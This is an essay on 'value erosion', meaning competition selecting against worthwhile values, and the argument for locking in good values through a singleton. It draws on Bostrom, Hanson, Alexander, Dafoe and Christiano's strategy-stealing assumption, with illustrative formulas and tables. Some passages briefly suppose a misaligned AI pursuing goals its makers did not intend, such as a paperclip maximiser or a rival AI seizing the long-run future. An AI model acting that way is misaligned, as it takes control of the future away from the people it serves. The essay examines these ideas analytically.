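# Value erosion under competition as an argument for locking in good values

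## The argument and the ideas it uses

Value erosion is the loss of what is worth having because competition favours agents who give it up. People who study the long-term future use the term for a slow failure in which civilisation survives, but over thousands or millions of years whatever grows fastest displaces the things that make life worthwhile. Some conclude that humanity should settle on good values early and make them last, before competition determines which values survive.

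Imagine two civilisations that begin to settle the stars at about the same time, close together in an otherwise empty region. One turns each star system into a home for many people with rich and happy lives. The other wants only to expand, and spends all of each system's matter and energy on reaching the next, so it moves slightly faster. It reaches more stars first and launches more ships from them. After long enough it may hold nearly everything, although it never attacked its neighbour and nobody in either civilisation changed their mind about what matters.

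In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) calls agents eudaemonic if, like the happy settlers, they spend some of their resources on things valuable in themselves, such as play, love or art. The expanding settlers are power maximisers, who want growth and resources for their own sake. The literature often calls such agents "locusts".

### The five premises

The argument for fixing good values early runs as follows.

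1. Without a singleton (a single decision-making power at the top of the world order), agents compete for resources over very long periods.
2. Competition favours values that spread, and these differ from good values.
3. Little of value therefore survives.
4. People could fix good values before this happens.
5. The expected gain from trying exceeds the risk of fixing bad values.

The idea began in work on extraterrestrial life. Hanson (1998), an economist, asked in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* how colonists would behave after spreading for long enough that selection had shaped their behaviour, and found that those with the highest average speed would make up the leading edge. He compared the result to a wildfire and offered it as a possible reason why the sky looks empty. Six years later Bostrom extended the idea to all future evolution, including that of minds that run as software, and argued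 that only a singleton could steer it. Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, applied it to any contest in which a competitor can get ahead by sacrificing something else of value, and hoped for a "Gardener", an entity that optimises for human values. Dafoe (2022), in the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, reached the same mechanism by considering the race to build advanced AI, in which developers who cut corners on safety trade something of value for performance. Competitors can trade away privacy or equality in the same way. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, credits Dafoe with the name "value erosion", and separates the question of whether anyone chose the future from the question of whether it is any good, which earlier writers had tended to conflate.

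### Competition and selection

Premise 1 covers more than the absence of a world government. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, which can stop any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a dominant AI, or a moral code that spreads to everyone because its followers favour one another. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed within reach.

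Whether anything of this sort will exist is an open question. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, makes the mix of greedy and restrained descendants depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Assadi names three conditions that could keep competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage for defence. If competition decides whenever all three are missing, then

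P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of these)

Assadi doesn't argue for particular numbers. Someone who put each factor at 70% would get a floor of about 34%, which they would then need to lower to account for the chance that extinction or an AI takeover comes first.

Defence dominance, where holding territory takes far fewer resources than seizing it, is an exception to premise 1, since it could relieve the pressure while leaving many powers in place. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islanders, hunter-gatherers whom farming peoples could not displace until ships could reach them. But defence protects only what someone already holds, so the unclaimed resources of space (the cosmic commons) would still go to whoever arrived first.

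The mechanism in premise 2 is selection. Some agents grow faster than others and their successors resemble them, so their kind makes up a rising share of the total. This doesn't require anyone to act maliciously or to decide that it should happen. Over a long time, small differences in growth are enough. If two populations start out equal and one gains 1% a year on the other, it will be about 21,000 times as large after a thousand years.

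Premise 2 also requires that the values that spread are not the good ones. Assadi argues that selective fitness and moral worth are different properties, and that it would be strange if they matched perfectly. That seems right, but it shows only that there is some gap between them, and premise 3 requires a large one.

Assadi uses "evolutionary future" to mean a future that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen, whether good or bad. The rise of agriculture is probably a past example. Early farmers suffered more malnutrition and disease than foragers did, but farmland fed more people, and farmers tended to win fights over land. Value erosion is the bad kind of evolutionary future, though such a future need not be worthless. Assadi counts it as an existential catastrophe if the future falls dramatically short of what was possible.

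Value drift is any change in values, whatever the cause, such as grandchildren losing interest in the family religion. Value erosion is value drift caused by competition, as when the religion dies out because observant farmers keep losing their land to neighbours who work on the sabbath.

How much value competition destroys also depends on how value grows with resources. On a linear view, doubling the resources doubles the value if they are used equally well, so a second galaxy of happy lives is worth as much as the first. On a concave view, each further unit of resources adds less value. Someone who values variety might hold this view because they find the thousandth world much like the others. On a bounded view, total value has an upper limit, perhaps because a few thousand flourishing worlds would already contain everything worth having. The formulas below are illustrative, and each gives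 a single galaxy a value of 1.

| View | Formula (R = galaxies) | 1 galaxy | 10 galaxies | 100 galaxies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | R | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Concave | log₂(1 + R) | 1 | 3.5 | 6.7 |
| Bounded | 2R / (1 + R) | 1 | 1.8 | 1.98 |

A good civilisation that ends up with one galaxy instead of a hundred loses 99% of the possible value under the linear formula and about half under the bounded one.

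### Fixing values, and when it would pay

Fixing values brings about a lock-in. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) say that a feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given time if a very well-informed observer would be notably uncertain about it before then and much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having a real chance. Human extinction is an example. The relevant kind here is global value lock-in. Before it, powerful actors might end up with many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

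The three prefer this to the definition in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, which says that lock-in makes key aspects of a civilisation's future almost impossible to change. They ask who would find change impossible if the beings in charge were designed to dislike it. They admit that under their own definition, a ruler's rash decree and the settled view of a society that has reflected for centuries can both count as lock-in, even though most people would feel very differently about the two.

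Competition can produce lock-in too. Dafoe warns that an ungoverned contest could entrench "impoverished values and forms of life". *AGI and Lock-in* describes a lock-in event in which independent groups send colonists in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible. Anyone who accepts the five premises is therefore recommending one lock-in to prevent another. Premise 4 also has a deadline, which may be when the first settlers scatter.

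Premise 5 is a bet, and a little algebra shows what it depends on. Let G be the value of the future if good values become fixed, B its value if bad ones do, and E the value of the evolutionary future that would otherwise follow. Let p be the probability that an attempt to fix values fixes good ones, and assume for simplicity that every attempt fixes something. The attempt is worth making if

p × G + (1 − p) × B > E, which is the same as p > (E − B) / (G − B).

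Suppose G is 100 and E is 10. If bad values would leave the future empty (B = 0), a 10% chance of success is enough to justify the attempt. If they would make the future as bad as good values would make it good (B = −100), the attempt needs a 55% chance. If competition alone would produce a fairly good world (E = 60, B = 0), it needs a 60% chance. These numbers are illustrative. Two people who agree about everything else can still reach opposite conclusions because they make different guesses about how bad a tyranny, or how good an unplanned future, would be.

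### Two neighbouring problems

Value erosion is a different danger from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals that its makers did not intend. Dafoe lists the two as separate clusters of risk, and a simple case shows why. Suppose every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. Some owners spend the proceeds on living well and on friends, music and gardens. Others have their systems reinvest everything. Eventually the owners who reinvest control most of the economy, even though every system has done what its owner wanted.

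Value erosion and misalignment are connected. A race that rewards cutting corners on safety makes misalignment more likely. Reliable alignment would also support premise 4, because much of the case in *AGI and Lock-in* that values could be made durable depends on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) with goals that its designers can set and check. Solving alignment would therefore make both good and bad values easier to lock in, while leaving value erosion in place.

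Value erosion also differs from negative-sum competition, which leaves every party worse off than an available agreement would. In an arms race, for instance, both sides would rather have small arsenals and spend the savings elsewhere, so both have a reason to want a treaty, even if trust and verification are hard. Similarly, two civilisations that hope to build something with the stars one day can agree not to burn them in a race. A power maximiser has no such reason to agree, because it wants expansion for its own sake and slowing down would mean giving that up. Better diplomacy may therefore prevent much waste but do little about selection for power maximisers.

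### Which premise each position disputes

Bostrom comes closest to accepting the whole argument, but only conditionally. He thinks nobody has strong grounds for being confident about whether competition will destroy what people value, but that if it would, a singleton is the only remedy. He treats what to promote today as a separate question, which leaves premise 5 open.

Those who think good values can survive competition reject premise 2. Most rely on the strategy-stealing assumption, the claim that agents with good values can copy any winning strategy and so have no built-in disadvantage. In the opening case, the happy civilisation could expand at full speed first and turn to good lives later. *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to Alexander, makes a different argument against the premise, that niceness can win if we assume people are 95% selfish rather than wholly so.

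People who think competition is safer than control mainly reject premise 5. If a state goes bad, its neighbours may overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example, but a bad singleton has no neighbours. Bostrom concedes that a singleton puts all the eggs in one basket. Some of them also doubt premise 3 because, as Assadi notes, today's world contains many good things and is largely the product of evolutionary processes.

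Premise 4 raises a different kind of doubt. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that institutions built on advanced AI could preserve any of a wide range of values for millions of years if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set up such institutions. Assadi is warier, because value erosion looks most threatening on the views of history in which leaders' decisions matter least. The people most worried about erosion therefore have some reason to doubt that a deliberate effort could stop it.

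## The case for control: selection removes what we value unless one power governs

Bostrom's case for a singleton starts by questioning the view that evolution, whether of genes, cultures or technologies, tends to improve things and will go on doing so. He calls this view Panglossian, after the tutor in Voltaire's *Candide* who insists that all is for the best. History seems to support it. Life on Earth began with simple replicators and now includes animals that think, talk and write music, and over the past few centuries people have become richer, healthier and better informed.

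### Why past progress is weak evidence

Only survivors can look back on their evolutionary record. Suppose life dies out on 99.9% of the planets where it starts, before anything evolves that can wonder where it came from. The inhabitants of the remaining 0.1% would see an unbroken climb from microbes to minds in their past, but so would the inhabitants of a universe where the climb nearly always succeeds. We therefore can't use this observation to determine which hypothesis is true. Bostrom thinks that only a much closer study of the details of evolutionary history could overcome this problem.

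The point applies to the rise of intelligent life but much less to recent progress, because people would still be here to notice if living standards had stagnated since 1700. For recent progress, Bostrom relies on a simpler objection, that a trend can end when the conditions behind it change. Dafoe (2022) suggests what those conditions might be. Industrial machinery made human labour more productive, and later economies rewarded countries whose people were educated and free. If AI replaces more labour than it assists, and governments can manage without their citizens' support, competition between countries may stop favouring their citizens' welfare.

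### How a rich world could end up empty

In a scenario Bostrom calls the Mindless Outsourcers, people learn to make emulations, which are working software copies of human brains, and some emulations copy themselves many times. Engineers then learn to separate a mind into modules for tasks such as arithmetic or language, and to connect modules from different minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together better and earn more, so the standard spreads. An emulation can now rent an arithmetic module when its accounts are due instead of knowing arithmetic itself. Later it can hire a module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually one that scans its goals and runs its life. Some emulations prefer to do these things themselves, but they are less efficient and are gradually outcompeted by those that outsource.

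Each purchase is sensible, and nobody decides to abolish minds. Yet the process may end in an economy of modules and vast assemblies of modules, none of them conscious. Bostrom compares these to corporations, which are complex but valued by most people only for what they do for human beings. A world that contained nothing else could have enormous wealth and nobody to enjoy it. The disaster in this scenario is the loss of minds of every kind. Bostrom has no objection to minds that run on silicon.

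Whether this could happen depends partly on engineering. The most efficient bundle of abilities might be roughly the size of a human mind, because modules for mathematics, language and decision-making have to be compatible to work together. Bostrom accepts that this is possible but sees no reason to count on it. Human minds evolved within the limits of neurons, and software that can copy modules freely and send large amounts of data between them has different limits. The scenario also requires the efficient arrangements to lack consciousness, which he suggests is possible but doesn't argue for.

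His other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, is easier to believe because it needs no theory about which systems have experiences. The workers are conscious, but the things they might have enjoyed are gone. People play, joke, dance and fall in love because these habits helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a different economy, the fittest way to live might be non-stop drudgery aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

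### Why people still have time for art

Bostrom gives two reasons why so many people today live well above subsistence despite such harsh competition: humans reproduce slowly, and they are out of evolutionary equilibrium, meaning that their tastes evolved in an older environment and don't maximise reproduction in this one. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but very few men do. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support.

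When Bostrom wrote *The Future of Humanity*, world population was growing by just over 1% a year, and the world economy had grown by about 3% a year over three decades. Average income could rise because the economy was growing faster than the population. If social conditions stayed the same, Bostrom would expect people to evolve an aversion to contraceptives and a strong desire for big families, until population growth caught up. Culture could raise population growth sooner. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, average nine births per woman, and their numbers have grown even though many members leave. Emulations could remove the biological limits on population growth, since a population that copies itself might double in days, which could drive incomes down to subsistence almost at once.

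Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* is the popular statement of the argument. Its title refers to the god to whom, in the old stories, parents sacrificed their children in exchange for victory. The essay gives the example of a few rats that arrive on an island full of food and spend their days making great art. They breed until the island can feed no more of them. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die in each generation. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that tries to revive it dies out.

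Alexander names four things that have kept human societies from ending up like the rats. Societies have had spare resources. Bodies have physical limits, so even a slave owner must let his slaves eat and sleep, and a woman can have only about one baby every nine months. Companies and politicians have had to please customers, workers and voters. People have also coordinated through governments, customs and religions. He expects technology to weaken the first three. For example, a coffee plantation must treat its pickers well enough to keep them, but only until a robot can pick coffee more cheaply.

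Many of his other examples, such as arms races, are negative-sum competitions. The rat example illustrates value erosion better, because the sect that gave up art is doing well and has no reason to sign a treaty.

Play and art might also survive as a form of advertising, if future agents need to prove their qualities to each other. People sang and dressed up long before modern plenty, and animals make extravagant displays too. A peacock's tail is a reliable sign of health because a sick peacock couldn't grow one. Bostrom gives several reasons for doubt. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, and emulations can reproduce without mates. Agents may also find ways to prove their qualities that use fewer resources. A bank considering a loan looks at the applicant's statements rather than his watch, and a future auditor might inspect a mind directly. Some displays are also not worth preserving.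 At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, on the north-west coast of America, rival chiefs publicly destroyed huge amounts of wealth. Bostrom doesn't rule out that display will save something we value. But for display to save art, agents would have to keep needing signals that take a lot of resources to produce, and art would have to remain a competitive alternative to audits.

### How small advantages compound

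Bostrom's argument contains no equations, but a little arithmetic shows why even a slight handicap could matter. Suppose the resources of eudaemonic agents grow at a rate r and those of power maximisers at r + s, where s is the maximisers' advantage. After t years, the odds between the two groups are

eudaemonic : maximising = (starting odds) × e^(−st)

The common growth rate r cancels out, so faster growth across the whole economy does not protect the eudaemonic agents' share. For that share to fall from 99% to 1%, the odds must go from 99:1 to 1:99, a change by a factor of 9,801. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, so the fall takes about 9.19 / s years.

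| Advantage per year (s) | Years for the eudaemonic share to fall from 99% to 50% | Years to fall from 99% to 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01% | 46,000 | 92,000 |
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 9,200 |
| 1% | 460 | 920 |

The decline is hard to see at first. Eudaemonic agents would still hold about 97% after a thousand years if their competitors had a 0.1% advantage. Dafoe notes that gradual erosion may be easier to observe and manage than a sudden catastrophe, but may also not attract enough attention in time.

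The calculation assumes a constant advantage, but the advantage could shrink if power maximisers ran out of things to sacrifice or eudaemonic agents learned to expand more efficiently. The eudaemonic share depends on the advantage added up over time. An advantage of 1% a year that lasted only a century would cut that share from 99% to about 97%, after which it would stay constant.

The argument also assumes that descendants keep their lineage's values. Alexander describes Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members try to have as many children as possible. Its supporters calculated that if they began as 2% of the population and had eight children per couple while everyone else had two, they would make up half the population within three generations. That is correct if all the children stay, but the supporters admitted that about 80% of very religious children leave their church as adults.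 If Quiverfull did no better, only 1.6 of each couple's eight children would remain, fewer than the two needed to replace their parents, and the movement would shrink. The Hutterites have also lost many members, but have kept enough to grow. A lineage's growth therefore depends on how faithfully it passes on its values as well as on how fast it multiplies. Emulations might pass theirs on very faithfully, since a copy starts out identical to the original.

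Finally, the calculation assumes that nobody does anything about it.

### Preventing power maximisers, or changing what wins

One response would be to stop power maximisers from arising. In software, error checking and encryption could make accidental copying changes extremely rare, but agents also change as they learn, enhance themselves and pick up new ideas, and combinations of mental modules may have unforeseen effects. Someone who starts out loving music could end up caring only about growth. To rule out every such case, a society might have to ban personal experiment, enhancement and any change in its own organisation. Eudaemonic agents would survive there but lose the chance to discover or become anything new. Bostrom calls this a fossilised world and thinks it undesirable in itself.

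He calls prevention a non-starter because it would fail even if nobody ever changed. Some people alive today would happily copy themselves as often as they could and give up all leisure to get ahead. Prevention would require removing them from the population, and he sees no practical and ethical way to do that. Removing most of them would only delay the outcome. If power maximisers have an advantage of 1% a year, cutting their starting share from 1% to one in a million delays the day when they own half of everything by about 920 years.

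Bostrom would keep some preventive measures as a supplement, such as laws against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values. He also suggests safety pacts, in which an agent about to modify itself gives trusted friends, or a copy of itself, the power to undo the change if its earlier self would have disapproved.

The alternative is to change the fitness function, the relation between an agent's traits and how fast its kind spreads. Laws and customs already do this by affecting who gets rich and who can afford a family. Bostrom proposes adjusting them deliberately. In his scenario, outsourcing is the most efficient way to do many jobs, so an outright ban would be expensive. He prefers to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic agents. Outsourcing would then continue where it brings the largest returns, and the tax could be set high enough for eudaemonic agents to thrive.

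Suppose eudaemonic agents' wealth grows by 2% a year and power maximisers' by 3%, and each group owns half of the total. A levy of 0.5% a year on the maximisers' wealth, paid to the eudaemonic agents, leaves both groups growing at 2.5%, so their shares stay equal. This doesn't require eliminating the maximisers, who keep most of their gains.

Bostrom doesn't want to eliminate all non-eudaemonic agents, since many would be harmless or useful. Robots that owned property but felt nothing might reduce eudaemonic agents' share of the world's resources but increase the total so much that those agents ended up with more. He wants to maximise the amount that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least keep it above zero.

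### Why markets would not protect eudaemonic agents

Bostrom has three reasons for doubting that a free market would be enough without a tax. The need for a tax isn't obvious, since people who love music pay for it, and governments see no special need to tax investment so that people will consume more. Perhaps eudaemonic agents could likewise buy the lives they want, and invest alongside everyone else.

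Property rights may not hold. Power maximisers who became strong enough could seize what others own in a coup, or take it gradually by influencing the law. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but he expects the more productive side to come out ahead. Even perfectly enforced property rights would not protect the cosmic commons.

A population may also lose its values gradually. A eudaemonic population lasts only if its members live indefinitely without changing their values, have descendants who fully share those values, or gain as many converts as they lose. If one in a thousand became a power maximiser each year and none changed back, the eudaemonic share of the population would halve in about 700 years, even if both groups grew equally fast.

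The last reason is that the survival of eudaemonic life may be a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. A million people might all want such life to exist in the distant future, but each knows that one contribution makes almost no difference and spends the money on something else. Eudaemonic life then disappears, although they would all have preferred to pay into a fund to preserve it. The argument is weaker for the present, because people who enjoy music will buy their own. It applies to a far future that nobody deciding now will live to enjoy.

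### Why local control fails

A single country could introduce the levy alone. Its eudaemonic citizens would keep their half, and its economy would grow at 2.5% a year. Suppose a neighbouring power contains only power maximisers and grows at 3%. Selection would then act between the two countries, and if the first began with 99% of the world's resources, its share would fall to 1% after about 1,840 years. Bostrom thinks only a singleton could control evolution, mainly because any local power that gives up some productivity for the sake of good lives will eventually fall behind one that doesn't.

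Alexander makes the same argument about a walled garden, a society that keeps out dangerous ideas and makes business serve human interests. Outsiders still compete with it through trade, ideas and armies. The garden can lose, start competing as they do, or spend more and more of its wealth on keeping them out. Bostrom adds that the damage could come long before any defeat, because a country that expected its rivals to outgrow it might cut back on art and leisure straight away.

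Bostrom thinks a country that gave special support to eudaemonic activities would be at a disadvantage, because no such policy could maximise its productivity. He also assumes that growth eventually turns into power over others, which would be less true if defence took few enough resources.

Bostrom considers what would happen if the competition turned into open war. When two species fight over the same niche, the less efficient one usually dies out, but intelligent agents can form alliances, and eudaemonic agents and power maximisers might well fight on the same side. Advanced minds might even be able to prove that they had permanently committed themselves to an alliance, by letting others scan them and control their motives. Some eudaemonic agents could then bargain for protection when the war began and, if their side won, keep it permanently. But a permanent alliance that has defeated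 everyone else and enforces rules on its members is a singleton. Bostrom concludes that it would be better to create one directly, without the war.

### How little the singleton would have to fix

A singleton can sustain the levy because it has no rival that could outgrow it. It might do little else. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom imagines a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background conditions and that the people living under it hardly notice in daily life. People with quite different ideas of a good life could live side by side. They could experiment freely, because the singleton could still step in later if some development threatened its constitution.

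His conclusion is therefore weaker than "lock in our values". It requires only that competition stay limited and that eudaemonic agents stay protected enough to survive. Someone could accept the whole argument and still let later generations decide what the best lives are like or how much of space to settle.

Even this isn't neutral, because officials must decide which minds qualify as eudaemonic before subsidising them, and if the answer depends on consciousness they will need a test for it. The limit on competition must also be hard to repeal, since a later generation that repealed it would restart the process it was meant to stop. The requirement goes further in space, where Bostrom suggests that a singleton could give all its colonists a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws and to pass that desire on to their descendants. This would lock in at least one value, and Bostrom suggests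 that the singleton could put off large-scale settlement until it knew how to do it reliably.

Alexander asks for much more, because he wants his Gardener to rule the whole universe. He expects it to be a superintelligent machine that improves itself too quickly for any competitor to catch up. He is also surer than Bostrom about the effects of unrestrained competition, which he thinks would not leave human values even one galaxy.

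Alexander has some sympathy with the case for monarchy because a monarch who has beaten every rival has no competitive pressure to obey. He admits, though, that the country then depends on one person's whims and could end up with a ruler like Stalin. Real monarchs are less free than this, because they rely on generals and officials who compete with one another and can replace them. A singleton could have the same problem, so Bostrom requires it to regulate competition among its own members as well as to have no outside rivals.

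In 2005 Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. He pointed to the growth of political organisation from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. Better surveillance and reliable lie detection could make a singleton easier to form, while widespread cryptography could make it harder, at least if the singleton relied on strong central control.

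## The case that good values can compete

Bostrom's eudaemonic agents fall behind because they spend part of their income on good lives while their rivals reinvest everything. But they could postpone that spending. A civilisation that wants happy people in as many star systems as possible has the same reason as a power maximiser to reach those systems early, and it can create the happy people later. If it loses almost nothing by waiting, premise 2 fails, and good values don't need a singleton to protect them from selection.

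### Expand first, live well later

The most detailed version of this argument concerns space settlement. The fastest settlers would probably be self-replicating probes, which travel to a star, use its material to build more probes, and launch those at further stars and eventually at other galaxies. Suppose the happy civilisation from the opening example sends out the same probes as its expansionist neighbour, with one extra instruction to stop building probes and start creating good lives when there is nothing left to reach.

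The extra instruction would take up very little room. A probe has to navigate, mine and build factories without help, so it needs AI software, star charts and a vast engineering library, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). An instruction about what to do at the end might add a billionth to this. It wouldn't have to describe a good life, since an instruction to obey later messages from home would be enough. Data storage also makes up little of a probe's mass, which is mostly engines, fuel, shielding and machinery. If storage is a thousandth of the total, the instruction might slow the probe by about one part in a trillion.

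While the expansionists travel 10 billion light-years, the happy civilisation would then travel 9,999,999,999.99. The difference of 0.01 light-years is far less than the usual distance between neighbouring stars. Meteorite impacts, supernovas and the uneven spacing of stars would affect the race much more.

Even so small a handicap would be decisive if the race went on for ever. But the universe is expanding, and distant galaxies recede faster than near ones, so probes can only ever reach galaxies within some billions of light-years. Suppose the happy civilisation has a head start of 10 light-years in some direction. Ignoring the expansion of space during the journey, various handicaps would have these effects:

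| Speed handicap | Distance lost over 10 billion light-years | Distance at which the head start is gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in a trillion | 0.01 light-years | 10 trillion light-years |
| One in a billion | 10 light-years | 10 billion light-years |
| One in a million | 10,000 light-years | 10 million light-years |
| 1% | 100 million light-years | 1,000 light-years |

With a handicap of one in a trillion, settlers run out of reachable galaxies long before selection can have any effect, but a 1% handicap erases the head start before they have crossed a small part of their own galaxy.

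Selection also needs variation, and error checking makes copying errors so rare in software that a fleet of happy probes would be unlikely to produce power maximisers by accident. Bostrom's warning that minds also change as they learn applies less to a probe that repeats a fixed routine than to a person who keeps enhancing herself.

The expansionists might burn resources for extra speed, for example by dismantling solar systems to launch a few faster ships. The happy civilisation could do the same while there was still a lot of territory to reach, because the extra territory would support more good lives than the burned systems could have. It would stop as the universe filled up, because it would want to use the last stars rather than burn them.

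Hanson accepts much of this. He agrees that whoever controls a large part of the early frontier can end up with a large part of the unburned resources, if they first compete as aggressively as everyone else and use a system only once it has fallen too far behind the frontier to matter. He adds that this takes great foresight and self-control. One reply is that programming patience into a probe is easier than finding a person willing to wait billions of years, though the designer still needs the foresight to do it before launch.

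The people launching self-replicating probes might also have commercial and political reasons to give them a purpose. The first launches would require mobilising enormous resources, and few people would support filling the universe with replicators for no reason. More would support probes that eventually did something they valued. But that could be a private paradise for the investors, so this is stronger evidence that the probes would have some purpose than that the purpose would be good.

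### Selection for patience

Christiano (2013), in *Why might the future be good?*, argues more broadly that selection favours patient agents, whatever they value. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive, gather resources and produce successors with the same aims. An altruist who saw a rival filling the universe with copies of himself would expand too, or organise others to stop him, rather than start making people happy while he expanded unchecked.

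Suppose two families earn 5% a year on their wealth, and one spends 3% of its wealth each year while the other spends 1%. Their fortunes grow by about 2% and 4% a year. If they start out equal, the patient family will be about 16,000 times as rich after 500 years. The result is the same whether that family is saving for a hospital or a statue of its founder.

The past doesn't look much like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. Animals, including people, rarely plan backwards from a distant goal, so evolution worked through short-sighted drives that happened to make them multiply. People also can't copy their values reliably. Children may not share their parents' values, and a charitable foundation can only grow by hiring staff, who gradually pull its aims back towards those of the people available to hire. Software agents might be able to plan over long periods and copy themselves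 faithfully. Selection would then no longer favour some ultimate goals over others.

Patient agents could still want terrible things, but Christiano thinks that people's long-term preferences are fairly close to their stated moral views. He thinks a future built on a mixture of those preferences might be 10 times worse than one built on his own values, but probably not 1,000 times worse. He also expects altruists to create most of the value in the future even if they control only 1% of the resources. He therefore worries less about spreading altruism than about preventing disruptions to civilisation, which is nearly the opposite of the advice to lock in good values quickly.

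*Should we expect the future to be good?*, a critique from a 2024 fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, tests this with the replicator equation, a standard model of how the shares of competing groups change:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which it spreads, and f̄ is the average rate across the population. A group's share rises whenever it spreads faster than average. Suppose patient altruists start at 1% with a rate of 1.5, and everyone else has short-term aims and a rate of 1. The altruists reach about 60% after ten years. If there is also a group of fanatics who care about the distant future, starting at 0.2% with a rate of 1.8, the altruists' share peaks at just over 20% and then falls, while the fanatics' share keeps rising.

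These rates are made up, and the critique acknowledges that no group is likely to stay ahead permanently. But the model does show that beating impatient people isn't enough. Fanatics have often recruited well in times of fear and crisis, and they may hesitate less than altruists. An altruist who worries about being wrong has a reason to avoid drastic and irreversible steps, and that caution could erase the advantage she gets from being patient.

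### Copying a winning strategy

Christiano later developed the idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence, which they can later use for whatever they decide they want. A utilitarian and an AI that wants only paperclips could thus behave identically until the very end, when the utilitarian makes happy minds and the AI makes paperclips. If people with good values started with 99% of the world's resources, they should expect to end up with about 99% of the influence.

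*Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* proves a theorem behind this. Players divide a fixed prize under rules that treat everyone alike, and payoffs may depend on some fact that nobody knows. For any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize, provided it knows the other side's policy.

In the proof, a coalition copies its opponent's strategy. Suppose the coalition has 99 players and faces one outsider, who chooses her moves according to some random rule. Each of the 99 separately uses the same rule. Since the game is the same for every player, all 100 have the same expected share, so the outsider can expect only 1% of the prize. The coalition doesn't need to know the hidden fact, because any strategy that exploits it would work equally well for all of them.

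A minority has no guarantee of keeping its share of resources. Suppose everyone picks a number from 1 to 1,000 and the prize goes to those who picked the most popular one. A majority coalition can agree on a random number, leaving each outsider with a one in a thousand chance of guessing it. Altruists with 1% of the resources might therefore end up with much less than 1% if everyone else combined against them.

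Real competitors are also in different positions. A country with many farms can't directly copy a strategy that depends on having many rockets. It would have to find an equivalent strategy for its own circumstances, and it isn't obvious how to do that in general.

In the discussion under Christiano's essay, Wei Dai doubts that people would understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and adds that an AI that defers to them would also defer to their mistakes. Christiano answers that people can ask for influence in general instead of choosing the plan themselves. "Make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" leaves the AI free to find the best strategy, while "start a car company" doesn't. Christiano also accepts in the essay that a rival AI may care more about the long term than people do, but he treats this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change how the competition works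 afterwards. Wei Dai finds that too glib, since people could still lose much of the universe to a rival with a one-time advantage. Christiano replies that he does worry about people who neither understand nor care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new ways to spoil it.

In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano describes how delegation might work. Alice and Bob are rivals, and each has an AI that earns money, fights if necessary and keeps its owner safe. Meanwhile, Alice and Bob take their time deciding what they want, and the contest has little effect on their conclusions. In the discussion, Christiano guesses that each year of delay in settling space reduces its value by about a billionth. Ten years of thought would then reduce it by one part in a hundred million, as long as nobody used those years to get ahead.

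Wei Dai worries that people think well partly because they compete. In this view, the habits of reasoning that came out of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or because other societies feared conquest or wanted to match Europe's living standards. Without that pressure, standards of reasoning might drift like fashions in clothing. Wei Dai expects more than half of the future's potential value to be lost to bad deliberation. Christiano guesses that about 10% will be lost to mistakes that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% to harder ones. He thinks competition might halve the first loss but would do little about the second. Both estimates rest on little data. If Wei Dai is right, shielding people from competition could lose more value than selection would have.

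### Rivals who want the waste

The paperclip maximiser is an easy opponent to bargain with because it wants to use resources eventually, so it would gain from a treaty against wasting them. Better ways of making binding promises could therefore prevent much negative-sum competition.

A power maximiser wouldn't sign such an agreement. Suppose that burning an entire galaxy makes the trip to the next one 1% faster. The happy civilisation doesn't want to do this, because it wants to live in the galaxy. If it holds back, it has the 1% handicap in the last row of the table. If it copies its rival, it keeps pace but destroys the places it wanted to live in. Showing restraint can persuade a rival who would also like to stop, but not one who enjoys the race. The remaining options are to prevent such agents from arising or to keep them from growing, which brings back the case for control. The threat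 would be smaller if settlers could defend their territory with few resources, or if burning a galaxy added very little speed.

Defenders of the strategy-stealing assumption can object that this opponent, a power maximiser, was chosen to beat good values. For almost any good values, someone can imagine a rival that wants what those values forbid. Good values probably can't match every possible rival, but they only need to match the ones that actually appear. Somebody has to create a power maximiser, and most creators want something other than growth.

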